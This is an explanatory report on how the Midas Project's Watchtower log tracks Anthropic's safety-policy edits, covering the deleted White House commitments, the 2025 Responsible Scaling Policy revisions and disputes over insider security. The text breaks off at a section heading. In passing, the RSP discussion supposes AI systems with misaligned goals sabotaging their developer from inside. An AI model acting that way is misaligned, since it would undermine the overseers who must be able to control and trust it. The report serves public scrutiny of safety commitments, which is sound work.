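# Anthropic's policy edits and the Midas Project's Watchtower

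## What is Watchtower, and what had Anthropic promised?

The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, runs Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of alleged violations of them. In March 2025 the project reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had deleted from its website the safety commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025). The project later criticised revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

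This dispute mixes two questions that need separate answers: whether Anthropic disclosed an edit, and whether the edit weakened a commitment. A company can remove a text and still keep the promise in it, or it can weaken a promise openly, with a blog post and a list of changes.

### The Midas Project and its log

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024, after working at two groups in the animal movement, The Humane League and the Good Food Institute. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) said it would use public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance. The project's first target was Cognition, a startup building autonomous coding agents, which had said almost nothing publicly about how it would test its products for dangerous uses.

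According to a funding appeal that appears to date from late 2024, the Midas Project had one full-time employee, Johnston, and had run since that summer on less than $25,000 and volunteer work. Its campaign against Cognition had produced an acceptable use policy, but Johnston conceded that the group did not yet have a strong record of changing how AI companies evaluate risk.

The Midas Project takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders. That removes one source of bias, but the group is still a campaigner. According to its home page, when it finds a company backtracking, it documents the gap and then publicly presses for a correction with the help of employees, customers and civil-society allies. Anyone with an archived copy can check that a text changed, but the project's account of what the change means is an argument to be weighed.

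Watchtower's start date is uncertain. The funding appeal lists "an AI safety change monitoring platform" among the things the group had built since the summer of 2024. This is probably Watchtower, which would put its start in the second half of that year, but Johnston did not use the name there. The Seoul Tracker is a separate product that grades the safety frameworks sixteen companies promised to adopt at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Johnston launched it when the deadline fell in February 2025 and advised against taking the grades too seriously.

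In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the project's own newsletter, Gallagher writes that Watchtower follows "the major AI companies" and discusses entries on four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those entries concern the companies' frontier safety frameworks, of which the RSP is one. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025, but Gallagher gives no list showing whether Watchtower follows all twelve. The project also monitors more than the frameworks, since its March 2025 report concerned an ordinary page of Anthropic's website.

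Gallagher says the log tracks both changes to policies and violations of them, but gives no formal rule for telling the two apart, though the cases make the difference fairly clear. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The policy had not changed and, in the project's judgement, xAI had ignored it. The article puts Anthropic's case under a different heading, "Changing the rules", because Anthropic changed the wording of its policy.

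Accusations that a company violated its policy are much harder to settle than accusations that it edited one. xAI replied that its threshold did not apply to a model made for coding. OpenAI was accused of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards that its framework required. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that it was not. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to decide such disagreements before a model ships. With an edit, readers can compare two dated copies of the text to see whether anything changed, though they may still disagree about how much the change mattered and whether the company told anyone.

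The project does not explain how it notices edits, either on its home page or in Gallagher's article. It could use software to compare saved copies of web pages, have volunteers reread them, or rely on tips from outsiders. In a case about Google, the project asked the company whether it had published new risk evaluations for an upgraded model, then printed the spokesperson's answers. It does not say whether every company gets a chance to comment. A Watchtower entry can establish that an edit happened, but because the method of detection is unknown, a lack of entries is weak evidence that a policy stayed the same.

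### The White House commitments

The older of the two sets of promises dates from 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of that day's White House fact sheet, names seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

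The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company pledged to:

1. test its models before major releases, with its own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, societal harms and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments;
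3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of each significant new model;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
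8. build advanced AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments are voluntary and not legally binding, and the document contains no penalty and no body to check compliance. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, might still take an interest in a company that publicly breaks its word, but that case would be about misleading the public and would not make the pledges binding. The scope is also narrow, since pledges that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than the best available at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

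The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a change of president did not end them. Deleting a web page that lists the commitments breaks none of the eight, because the text does not require signatories to display them on their own websites or to announce their removal.

Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments in its Transparency Hub, a part of its website that also describes how it meets them. The web page mattered because Anthropic had presented the Hub as a way for the public to track those commitments. A reader who uses the list that way has good reason to think that a missing commitment has been dropped.

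### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of the RSP, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The RSP is also voluntary, but it is far more specific than the White House text, and it belongs to Anthropic alone, which writes, interprets and can amend it. The two sets of promises overlap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the document, says that the RSP "helps satisfy" the company's White House commitments.

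The policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model reached a specified level of ability, Anthropic had to have specified protections in place or hold back. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise to pause development and deployment without those protections dates to the first version.

The "if" is a capability threshold. The "then" is a standard of protection, which Anthropic numbers by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models when version 2.2 appeared in May 2025. It included training models to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is stricter, and Anthropic had not yet spelled out ASL-4. Each level has a Deployment Standard, against misuse of a model by the people who have access to it, and a Security Standard, against theft of its weights. Version 2.2 contained four thresholds:

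| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would then need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, by Anthropic's expectation |
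| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, and a written case that the company has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a similar written case |

Anthropic had to show that a model fell sufficiently far short of each threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. It also had to run a full round of tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. In practice, that meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The chief executive and the Responsible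 Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, made the final decision and reported it to the board.

If a model needed ASL-3 protection that Anthropic did not have ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

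In a policy built this way, much of the commitment depends on the definitions. Anthropic can keep the sentence "we will meet the ASL-3 Security Standard" and still change what it must do by changing which attackers the standard has to stop, as it did for some insiders in May 2025. The if-then structure lasted until February 2026, when version 3.0 separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it always intended the RSP to be "a living document".

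### Anthropic's rules for changing the policy

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's reports on model capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic promised to update the public version before any change took effect and to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on version 2.0 of October 2024, quotes the same rules from that version, so they were in force for both revisions of 2025.

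The rule covers "any differences", so Anthropic cannot omit a change because it considers it minor. But the rule sets no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could publish a new version hours before applying it. Nor does it require Anthropic to announce a change publicly or give a reason for it. Anthropic must consult the Trust, but the Trust cannot veto a change.

The rule also did not prevent Anthropic from weakening the policy, and a footnote disclosed in advance one case in which it might. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total danger. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

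Anthropic does more than the rule requires. Its web page on the policy lists every version with its effective date and comments on the revisions. For some revisions, it also links to a redline, a copy that marks every word added or deleted. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to log all further changes on that page and in the policy's changelog. Nothing comparable existed for the White House commitments, whose 2023 text contains no procedure for amending or withdrawing them.

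### Four tests of a quiet edit

"Quietly" was the word in the headline at People of Color in Tech, and it can mean several things. Four tests make it more exact:

1. **Notice.** Did Anthropic publish the new text before it took effect?
2. **Announcement.** Did Anthropic tell the public, in a post or a statement, that the text had changed?
3. **Changelog.** Did Anthropic enter the change in a dated list that readers can consult later?
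4. **Reason.** Did Anthropic explain why it made the change?

Anthropic had promised to give notice of changes to the RSP and to record them in a changelog, so failing to do either breaks a promise. Announcing the changes and giving reasons for them are only good practice. For the list of White House commitments, all four steps are only good practice.

An edit can do well on these tests and still remove something. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. In an entry dated 2 April, Anthropic said that within six weeks of 29 March it would either publish a new goal on data retention or announce that it would not. On 5 May it removed the section, logged the removal on the same page and said that it had already begun a major project on data retention and did not think a separate goal with a deadline made sense. The deletion was not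 quiet, but the four tests do not measure whether a project without a deadline is a weaker commitment than a goal with one.

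## Why did the White House commitments disappear from Anthropic's website?

Anthropic removed the commitments from its Transparency Hub in late February 2025 and gave no reason in its public replies. A careless edit while the company was reorganising the page fits the facts somewhat better than a political motive. Press reports mentioned the removal alongside Donald Trump's reversal of Joe Biden's AI policy, but little besides the timing suggests that the reversal prompted it. The commitments were back by the end of August 2025.

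### The deletion and Anthropic's replies

The list was only about three months old when the White House commitments disappeared from it. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported on 26 November 2024 that Anthropic had put 72 promises online, all made over the previous sixteen months. That period began in July 2023, so the White House commitments were probably the oldest on the list. Anthropic's policy chief told Swift that the company wanted to "walk the walk when you talk the talk", and that the effort might be the start of a standard for the industry. Anthropic also asked other AI companies for feedback. It could expect people to notice when part of the list disappeared, because it had offered the list as a possible model for others.

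The Midas Project described the deletion in a series of posts on X. According to People of Color in Tech, the posts singled out two of the eight pledges, one on sharing information about risks across the industry and one on research into bias and discrimination. The surviving copies of the Hub list all eight under a single heading, so Anthropic probably removed the whole set rather than only those two. A separate 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse stayed on the page.

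Watchtower's own assessment was reportedly milder than the headlines. It found little change in Anthropic's practices and asked the company to explain itself.

TechCrunch, ZDNET and People of Color in Tech covered the story on 5 and 6 March. Anthropic did not at first answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Clark then replied under the Midas Project's thread, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion". Clark added that Anthropic was working on a fix and continued to follow the White House commitments. The company later told TechCrunch that it stood by the commitments and would add a section clarifying how its work matched them.

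People of Color in Tech took Clark to mean that the removal was unintentional, but the words it quotes don't establish that. Someone at Anthropic could have deleted the list on purpose, believing that nothing of substance had changed, and then agreed to restore it after people complained. In the statement, Clark clearly answered whether Anthropic had dropped the commitments but did not explain why the list was removed.

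Anthropic handled disclosure of the deletion poorly. It did not announce the deletion or give a reason for it, and the Hub has no changelog. This broke none of Anthropic's own rules, but the public learned of the deletion from the Midas Project.

### Was Trump's reversal the motive?

The case for a political motive rests on other events in Washington at the time. People of Color in Tech noted that Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to advise companies on finding and correcting flaws such as bias in their models. It also cited the new order that followed, in which Trump told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and added that several technology companies had removed diversity language from their websites. TechCrunch and ZDNET also linked the edit to the change of policy.

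The list disappeared about five weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, when an AI company had some reason to look less attached to the previous administration. But People of Color in Tech cites no document or source inside Anthropic that connects the two events. It also reports that multiple technology companies confirmed after the election that their AI commitments had not changed.

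The revocation also did not cancel the pledges, which did not depend on who was president, so Anthropic had no need to remove them as expired.

Anthropic left the pledge on image-based sexual abuse on the page, although it came from the same administration and anyone removing traces of Biden could easily have found it. This also counts against a political purge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because action against sexual deepfakes had support in both parties and keeping the pledge carried no political risk.

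The language on discrimination is better evidence. The copy of the Hub last updated on 28 August 2025 still lists "societal impacts like representation and discrimination" among the risks Anthropic studies and describes research on discriminatory model outputs (Anthropic, 2025). A company trying to please an administration hostile to such work would have cut that language first. The same copy mentions the Pledge to America's Youth, a Trump White House initiative on AI education, so by then Anthropic was willing to display promises to both presidents.

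However, all of this evidence dates from after the press coverage, so it cannot rule out that someone made a political edit in February and that Anthropic reversed it in embarrassment.

The other possibility is that Anthropic removed the entry by accident while reorganising the page. According to People of Color in Tech, the page had previously been called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", so Anthropic had recently renamed it and may well have rebuilt it. Entries get lost that way, and Clark's mention of confusion and a fix sounds like a description of such a mistake. It is still odd that the missing entry was the most politically charged one. A careless edit seems more likely than a political one, but not by much, and Anthropic could settle the question by saying what happened.

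### Did Anthropic put the list back?

Anthropic restored the White House commitments to its website at some point between the press reports of early March and 28 August 2025. The August copy ends with a list of eight sets of voluntary commitments, including the White House commitments (item 4) and the pledge on image-based sexual abuse (item 7).

Anthropic had promised more than a restored list, though, and that part of the fix looks incomplete. Most topics in the Hub have a line headed "Related Commitments", which names the pledges that the work described there helps to meet. In the August copy, seven of the eight sets of commitments appear in at least one of these lines, but the 2023 White House commitments appear in none.

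Anthropic could have cited the White House commitments under three headings, which cover its payments to outsiders who find flaws in its models, its reports on what each new model can do, and its position on watermarks. The commitments address all three subjects. Under each heading Anthropic instead cites an international code of conduct from the G7, and under two of them it also cites pledges from a summit in Seoul. Readers who want to know how the company meets its promises to the White House have to work out for themselves which headings correspond to which commitments.

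Anthropic may have put the explanation elsewhere. It introduces the list as a summary of each commitment's core aims, with links to the full texts, so item 4 may have linked to a fuller entry on the live website. But the cross-references that would have been the obvious way to keep the promise are absent.

An archived copy for the first half of 2025 has the same list and the same gap. If the copy is older than the deletion, the cross-references were already missing in February and Anthropic removed only an entry from the list. If the copy is later, Anthropic may have removed the cross-references along with the entry and then restored only the entry.

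The copy's own date is unreliable. Anthropic (2024) marked it as last updated on 19 November 2024, but it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project the company launched in February 2025. The other clues conflict. The copy carries the newer title, "Transparency Hub", which would fit a date after the deletion. But it also refers to the UK AI Safety Institute, a name the British government dropped in February 2025. That would fit an earlier one, although web pages often keep old names for months.

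The Hub is therefore an unreliable record of its own changes. Anthropic keeps one archive for each half-year, so if a list disappears in February and returns by June, the single copy from that period will show it as present throughout. At least one "last updated" line was also out of date, so readers cannot rely on those lines to find out when the text changed.

Whether the list still includes the 2023 commitments in late 2026 is unconfirmed. Anthropic (2026) last updated the page on 23 July, and that version was still online in mid-November. The page has a section for the list of voluntary commitments, but the only White House commitments Anthropic cites in the lines under each topic are those on image-based sexual abuse. The company had revised those lines since August 2025 to add references to the Trusted Tech Alliance and to commitments from New Delhi, so it could easily have added the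 2023 commitments as well.

| Copy of the Hub | Are the 2023 commitments on the list? | Does any topic cite them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archive for January to June 2025 | Yes, as item 4 | No |
| 28 August 2025 | Yes, as item 4 | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Unconfirmed | No |

The July version predates another voluntary pledge, made with the Trump White House. In September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan built on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

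### Did Anthropic keep the commitments themselves?

A web page is poor evidence for Clark's claim, which was about conduct. The most systematic check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024.

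A company scored a point if its own published material showed that it met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They gathered blog posts, technical reports and policies by hand, used an AI search tool to find more, and stopped at 31 December 2024.

The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic was among the top six, which all scored at least 60% and were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

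The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of them scoring zero. Anthropic scored above zero, so it must have documented at least one of the three things the researchers looked for: security practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and still score zero if it published nothing about its security. A company that overstated its practices could also score higher than it deserved.

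Wang and colleagues turned the seventh commitment, whose mention of bias and discrimination drew the headlines, into four questions on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. None of the questions mentions bias by name, so readers could learn little from a high score about whether Anthropic was keeping the promise that People of Color in Tech put in its headline.

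The larger limitation is that the researchers stopped collecting evidence roughly two months before Anthropic deleted the list. Their scores give a baseline for its conduct but cannot show whether it changed afterwards.

The evidence for the later period comes mainly from Anthropic's own description of its work, which shows no general retreat. In August 2025 the company still reported that it had outsiders test its models, rewarded people who found flaws, and published a report with each new model family. By July 2026 it had added risk reports, due every three to six months and subject to outside review.

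Anthropic's record is weakest on watermarking. Claude had voice output by August 2025, and Anthropic said only that it was continuing to explore watermarking. This may not break the pledge, because the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants. Clark was probably right that the substance had not changed, though the evidence for this is largely Anthropic's own statements.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem across the industry. They write that companies often take documents down or bury them several layers deep in a website. They suggest that companies that sign such pledges publish a report six months later on what they did about each one. Anthropic's Hub is close to that format, and readers could use it to check the 2023 commitments if Anthropic added a few references to them.

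## What did the 2025 revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy change?

Anthropic revised the RSP twice in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, effective 31 March, added thresholds for more dangerous models but dropped a 2023 promise to plan one safety level ahead. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. Anthropic recorded all of these policy changes in the changelog but left the dropped promise out of the summary on its website.

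### The new thresholds in version 2.1

Anthropic wrote version 2.1 mainly to specify which capabilities would require more than ASL-3 protection. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it added the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns help to states, above CBRN-3, which concerns help to novices. Anthropic writes that a model crosses CBRN-4 if it can raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

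Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research into AI R&D-4, for automating entry-level work, and AI R&D-5, for dramatically faster progress, and quantified the second. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying 4.2-fold growth from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. A model crosses AI R&D-5 if it produces two years of growth at that rate in one year, which is roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The threshold is inexact because the 3-fold figure is an informal estimate.

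AI R&D-4 requires weaker security than AI R&D-5. The split may have lowered the protection for the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, depending on what version 2.0 required for the combined threshold. Anthropic does not give that requirement in either changelog entry, and its RSP page links to no redline for version 2.1, so readers have to compare the two documents themselves.

Anthropic also committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds each time it upgrades to a new set of safeguards, and to adding any threshold for which the upgraded safeguards would be too weak. This commitment first applied less than two months later, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4. The RSP page has no entry about such a review, and the next version of the policy did not come out until February 2026. Anthropic may have reviewed the list and found nothing to add, but outsiders cannot tell because it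 does not have to publish the result.

### Who left the scope of ASL-3 in version 2.2

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. In version 2.2, Anthropic kept this list but rewrote the footnote attached to "internal employees".

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
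| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic promises to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk", from insiders without persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights" |
| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access |
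| When Anthropic will go further | As part of its preparations for ASL-4 | As part of its preparations for "higher security levels" |

Version 2.1 explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excludes insiders who meet either condition, and "sophisticated" refers only to their access, not their skill. The new footnote therefore excludes an engineer who works with the weights and decides to sell them with no government involved. The old footnote did not, although Anthropic promised to mitigate only "most" insider risk, which gave it some leeway.

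The exclusion of state-compromised insiders changed less. In both versions, the standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and both give "insider compromise" as an example of how such a programme might work.

The new definitions also overlap. An employee who has no access today but could request it fits the descriptions of both a basic and a sophisticated risk. This overlap could matter because in October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that requires a justification and a colleague's approval. If Anthropic carried out that plan, many of the people who work with weights would be among those who "can request time-limited access", and the footnote would exclude them.

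### Was it a minor change?

Anthropic calls version 2.2 "a minor revision" on its RSP page and gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger behind CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people get hold of an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. The danger behind AI R&D-4 is mostly that AI systems sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal a model.

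Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this on 23 May, the day after the release. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" are or how many employees can access them. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase refers to any means of working with the weights other than a tightly restricted interface, in which case a large share of the technical staff could have access.

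Greenblatt also thought the change could expose the weights to outsiders. Anthropic must still withstand organised cybercrime groups, and hackers typically get in by taking over an insider's access. If many employees can reach the weights, and Anthropic has not secured the weights against them, it is hard to see how the weights could be highly protected against criminals who hijack those employees' accounts.

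An example with invented numbers shows why the share of staff matters so much. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and criminals take over five accounts at random. If 20 employees have access to the relevant systems, the criminals have about a 10% chance of getting at least one account that leads to the weights. If 400 have access, the chance is about 92%. In the first case, "minor" is a fair description because the company has exempted only 2% of its staff and can watch those 20 people closely, whereas in the second it has exempted 40%. The example understates the first company's risk a little, since real attackers choose their targets, and even a small exempted group consists of the people best placed to steal the weights.

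Greenblatt rejected Anthropic's reasons as well, arguing that a stolen model at the level of AI R&D-4 could speed up a less careful or hostile developer. ASL-3 security would also have to protect every later model until one crossed the next threshold, and by then the models would be far more powerful than Opus 4. The objection about theft is a good one, because Anthropic's answer on AI R&D-4 covers what a model might do inside the company, not what a thief might do with it. On CBRN-3, Greenblatt warned that a model stolen for its commercial value could then spread, but had some sympathy for the view that security matters less there. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of CBRN-3, so the edit probably had less effect immediately than it would have had on later models.

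The timing raised a separate suspicion. Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). In a longer report with the same title, Anthropic (2025) explained that it had started work on ASL-3 early because it expected coming models to require it. Greenblatt asked why a company that had prepared in advance would weaken its security requirement in the last week, unless its security fell short of the old one. If Anthropic had decided before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and its security did not meet the old footnote, it would have been breaking its own policy unless temporary measures made up for the shortfall. Greenblatt acknowledged that such measures were possible, and that Anthropic might have made the decision after 14 May. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic complied without knowing the date of that decision.

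The closest thing to a reply came six months later, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and argued that a corporate espionage team at one of them could extract the weights if a senior executive backed it. The RSP lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic must withstand.

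Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original RSP and works at Anthropic, also thought the update put this threat out of scope.

Karnofsky read "insider" to include people at partner companies, while Habryka and the people Habryka consulted took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people "sophisticated insiders", while other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. Karnofsky later explained that they had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky had asked around but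 still did not know why the footnote used different words.

That supports Greenblatt's complaint about the wording, but it does not show that the exempted group is large. On Karnofsky's last reading, the group could be quite small. The edit weakened the standard on any reading, but whether the change was "minor" depends on the size of the group, which the policy does not state. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing a rough percentage.

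### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first RSP, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before it built models that might approach it. The promise covered capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show when a model was getting close to those thresholds.

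Anthropic recorded that it had dropped this promise in the changelog entry for version 2.1, 52 days before it released Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" it because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and the old approach would add unnecessary complexity. The entry for version 2.0 does not mention the promise.

The journalist Garrison Lovely reported on the day of the release that Anthropic had launched a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. In that revision, Anthropic narrowed the meaning of "ASL", which had referred to both models and safeguards, to safeguards only. This helps explain why the company wanted to reword the promise, but according to the changelog, Anthropic decided to drop it in March 2025. If the promise had already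 disappeared from the text in October, Anthropic took more than five months to log its removal.

Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and cited the process for amending it. After publication, Anthropic added that the current RSP did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

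That is true, but it covers only part of the original promise. Version 2.2 contains the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds, and Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protection for Opus 4. But as Lovely replied, the policy lacks the detailed warning-sign evaluations. It also barely describes ASL-4 safeguards, beyond security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model weights.

Anthropic had withdrawn the 2023 promise before the release, so the release did not break it, but the remaining rule is weaker. Anthropic must describe the safeguards for each threshold "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold", so it can sell models under ASL-3 while still working out ASL-4.

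Lovely first wrote that Anthropic's version history did not flag the change, then updated the article to note that a redline on the same page discussed it. Both statements are correct. Anthropic's web summary of version 2.1 mentions the new duty to reconsider thresholds but not the promise it replaced. The redline is probably for version 2.2. If so, the sentence about the promise would appear there only as old changelog text, not marked as a change.

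### The Midas Project's critique

On 8 July 2025, the Midas Project published its own criticism, *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (Kelly, 2025). Kelly's main objection was that the thresholds were too high. With ASL-3 in place, Anthropic would not have to add deployment or security safeguards until a model crossed the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold. Kelly called both thresholds "astronomical" and argued that a model only halfway to either would already warrant much stronger protection.

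Kelly describes the policy accurately but leaves out two mitigating details. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic would still have to make a written case about misaligned goals, although that is neither a deployment nor a security standard. Anthropic must also treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, so stronger protections can start before Anthropic confirms a crossing. It applied them to Opus 4 without having definitively found that the model had crossed CBRN-3.

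In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than the company would like.

The height of the thresholds is a separate issue from the edits. When Anthropic added CBRN-4 in version 2.1, it filled a gap above CBRN-3, which made the policy more complete on that point. Kelly's other two complaints fit the insider footnote well. They were that last-minute changes had weakened the policy and that its unclear language made it hard for employees, outsiders and regulators to understand.

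Kelly's piece is an article rather than a Watchtower entry, and the best-known objections to the two weakened commitments came from people outside the project. Greenblatt's objection concerned the footnote, and Lovely's concerned ASL-4. The Anthropic entries cited in Gallagher's 2026 review of Watchtower's recent findings were about version 3.0 and the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California law. Gallagher did not set out to list every entry, so Watchtower may also have logged the 2025 revisions, but this is unconfirmed.

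### How quiet were the edits?

The four tests give a different result for each change:

| Change | Notice | Announcement | Changelog | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New thresholds and duty to reassess them (2.1) | Unconfirmed | Yes, on the RSP page | Yes | Yes, briefly |
| End of the promise to define the next level (2.1) | Unconfirmed | No, the web summary omits it | Yes | Yes |
| Narrower cover against insiders (2.2) | Unconfirmed | Yes, on the RSP page, as "minor" | Yes, with a redline | Yes, but not for the timing |

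Anthropic dates each version by when it took effect, not when it went online, so it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic gave advance notice of any of the revisions. Greenblatt called the change to the insider footnote quiet, but also thanked Anthropic for keeping a page that explains its revisions and makes them easy to see. "Quiet" better describes the removal of the ASL-4 promise, because the web summary did not show that Anthropic had dropped anything.

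Anthropic's rule requires it to record "any differences" between versions, but its changelog introduces the entry for version 2.0 as a description of "the most notable changes" and the entry for version 2.1 as a list of "key changes". A selective list does not meet that rule, and without a redline for version 2.1, readers cannot easily check what Anthropic left out.

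## Were the later policy changes made more openly?

Anthropic was mostly more open about the later changes. In December 2025 it announced a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), to meet California's new AI law. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 weakened the policy more than any earlier revision, but Anthropic explained its reasons at length the same day, more fully than it had for any other revision. However, it published no itemised list of what it had removed, and its announcement left out several of the cuts.

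### The separate document for California

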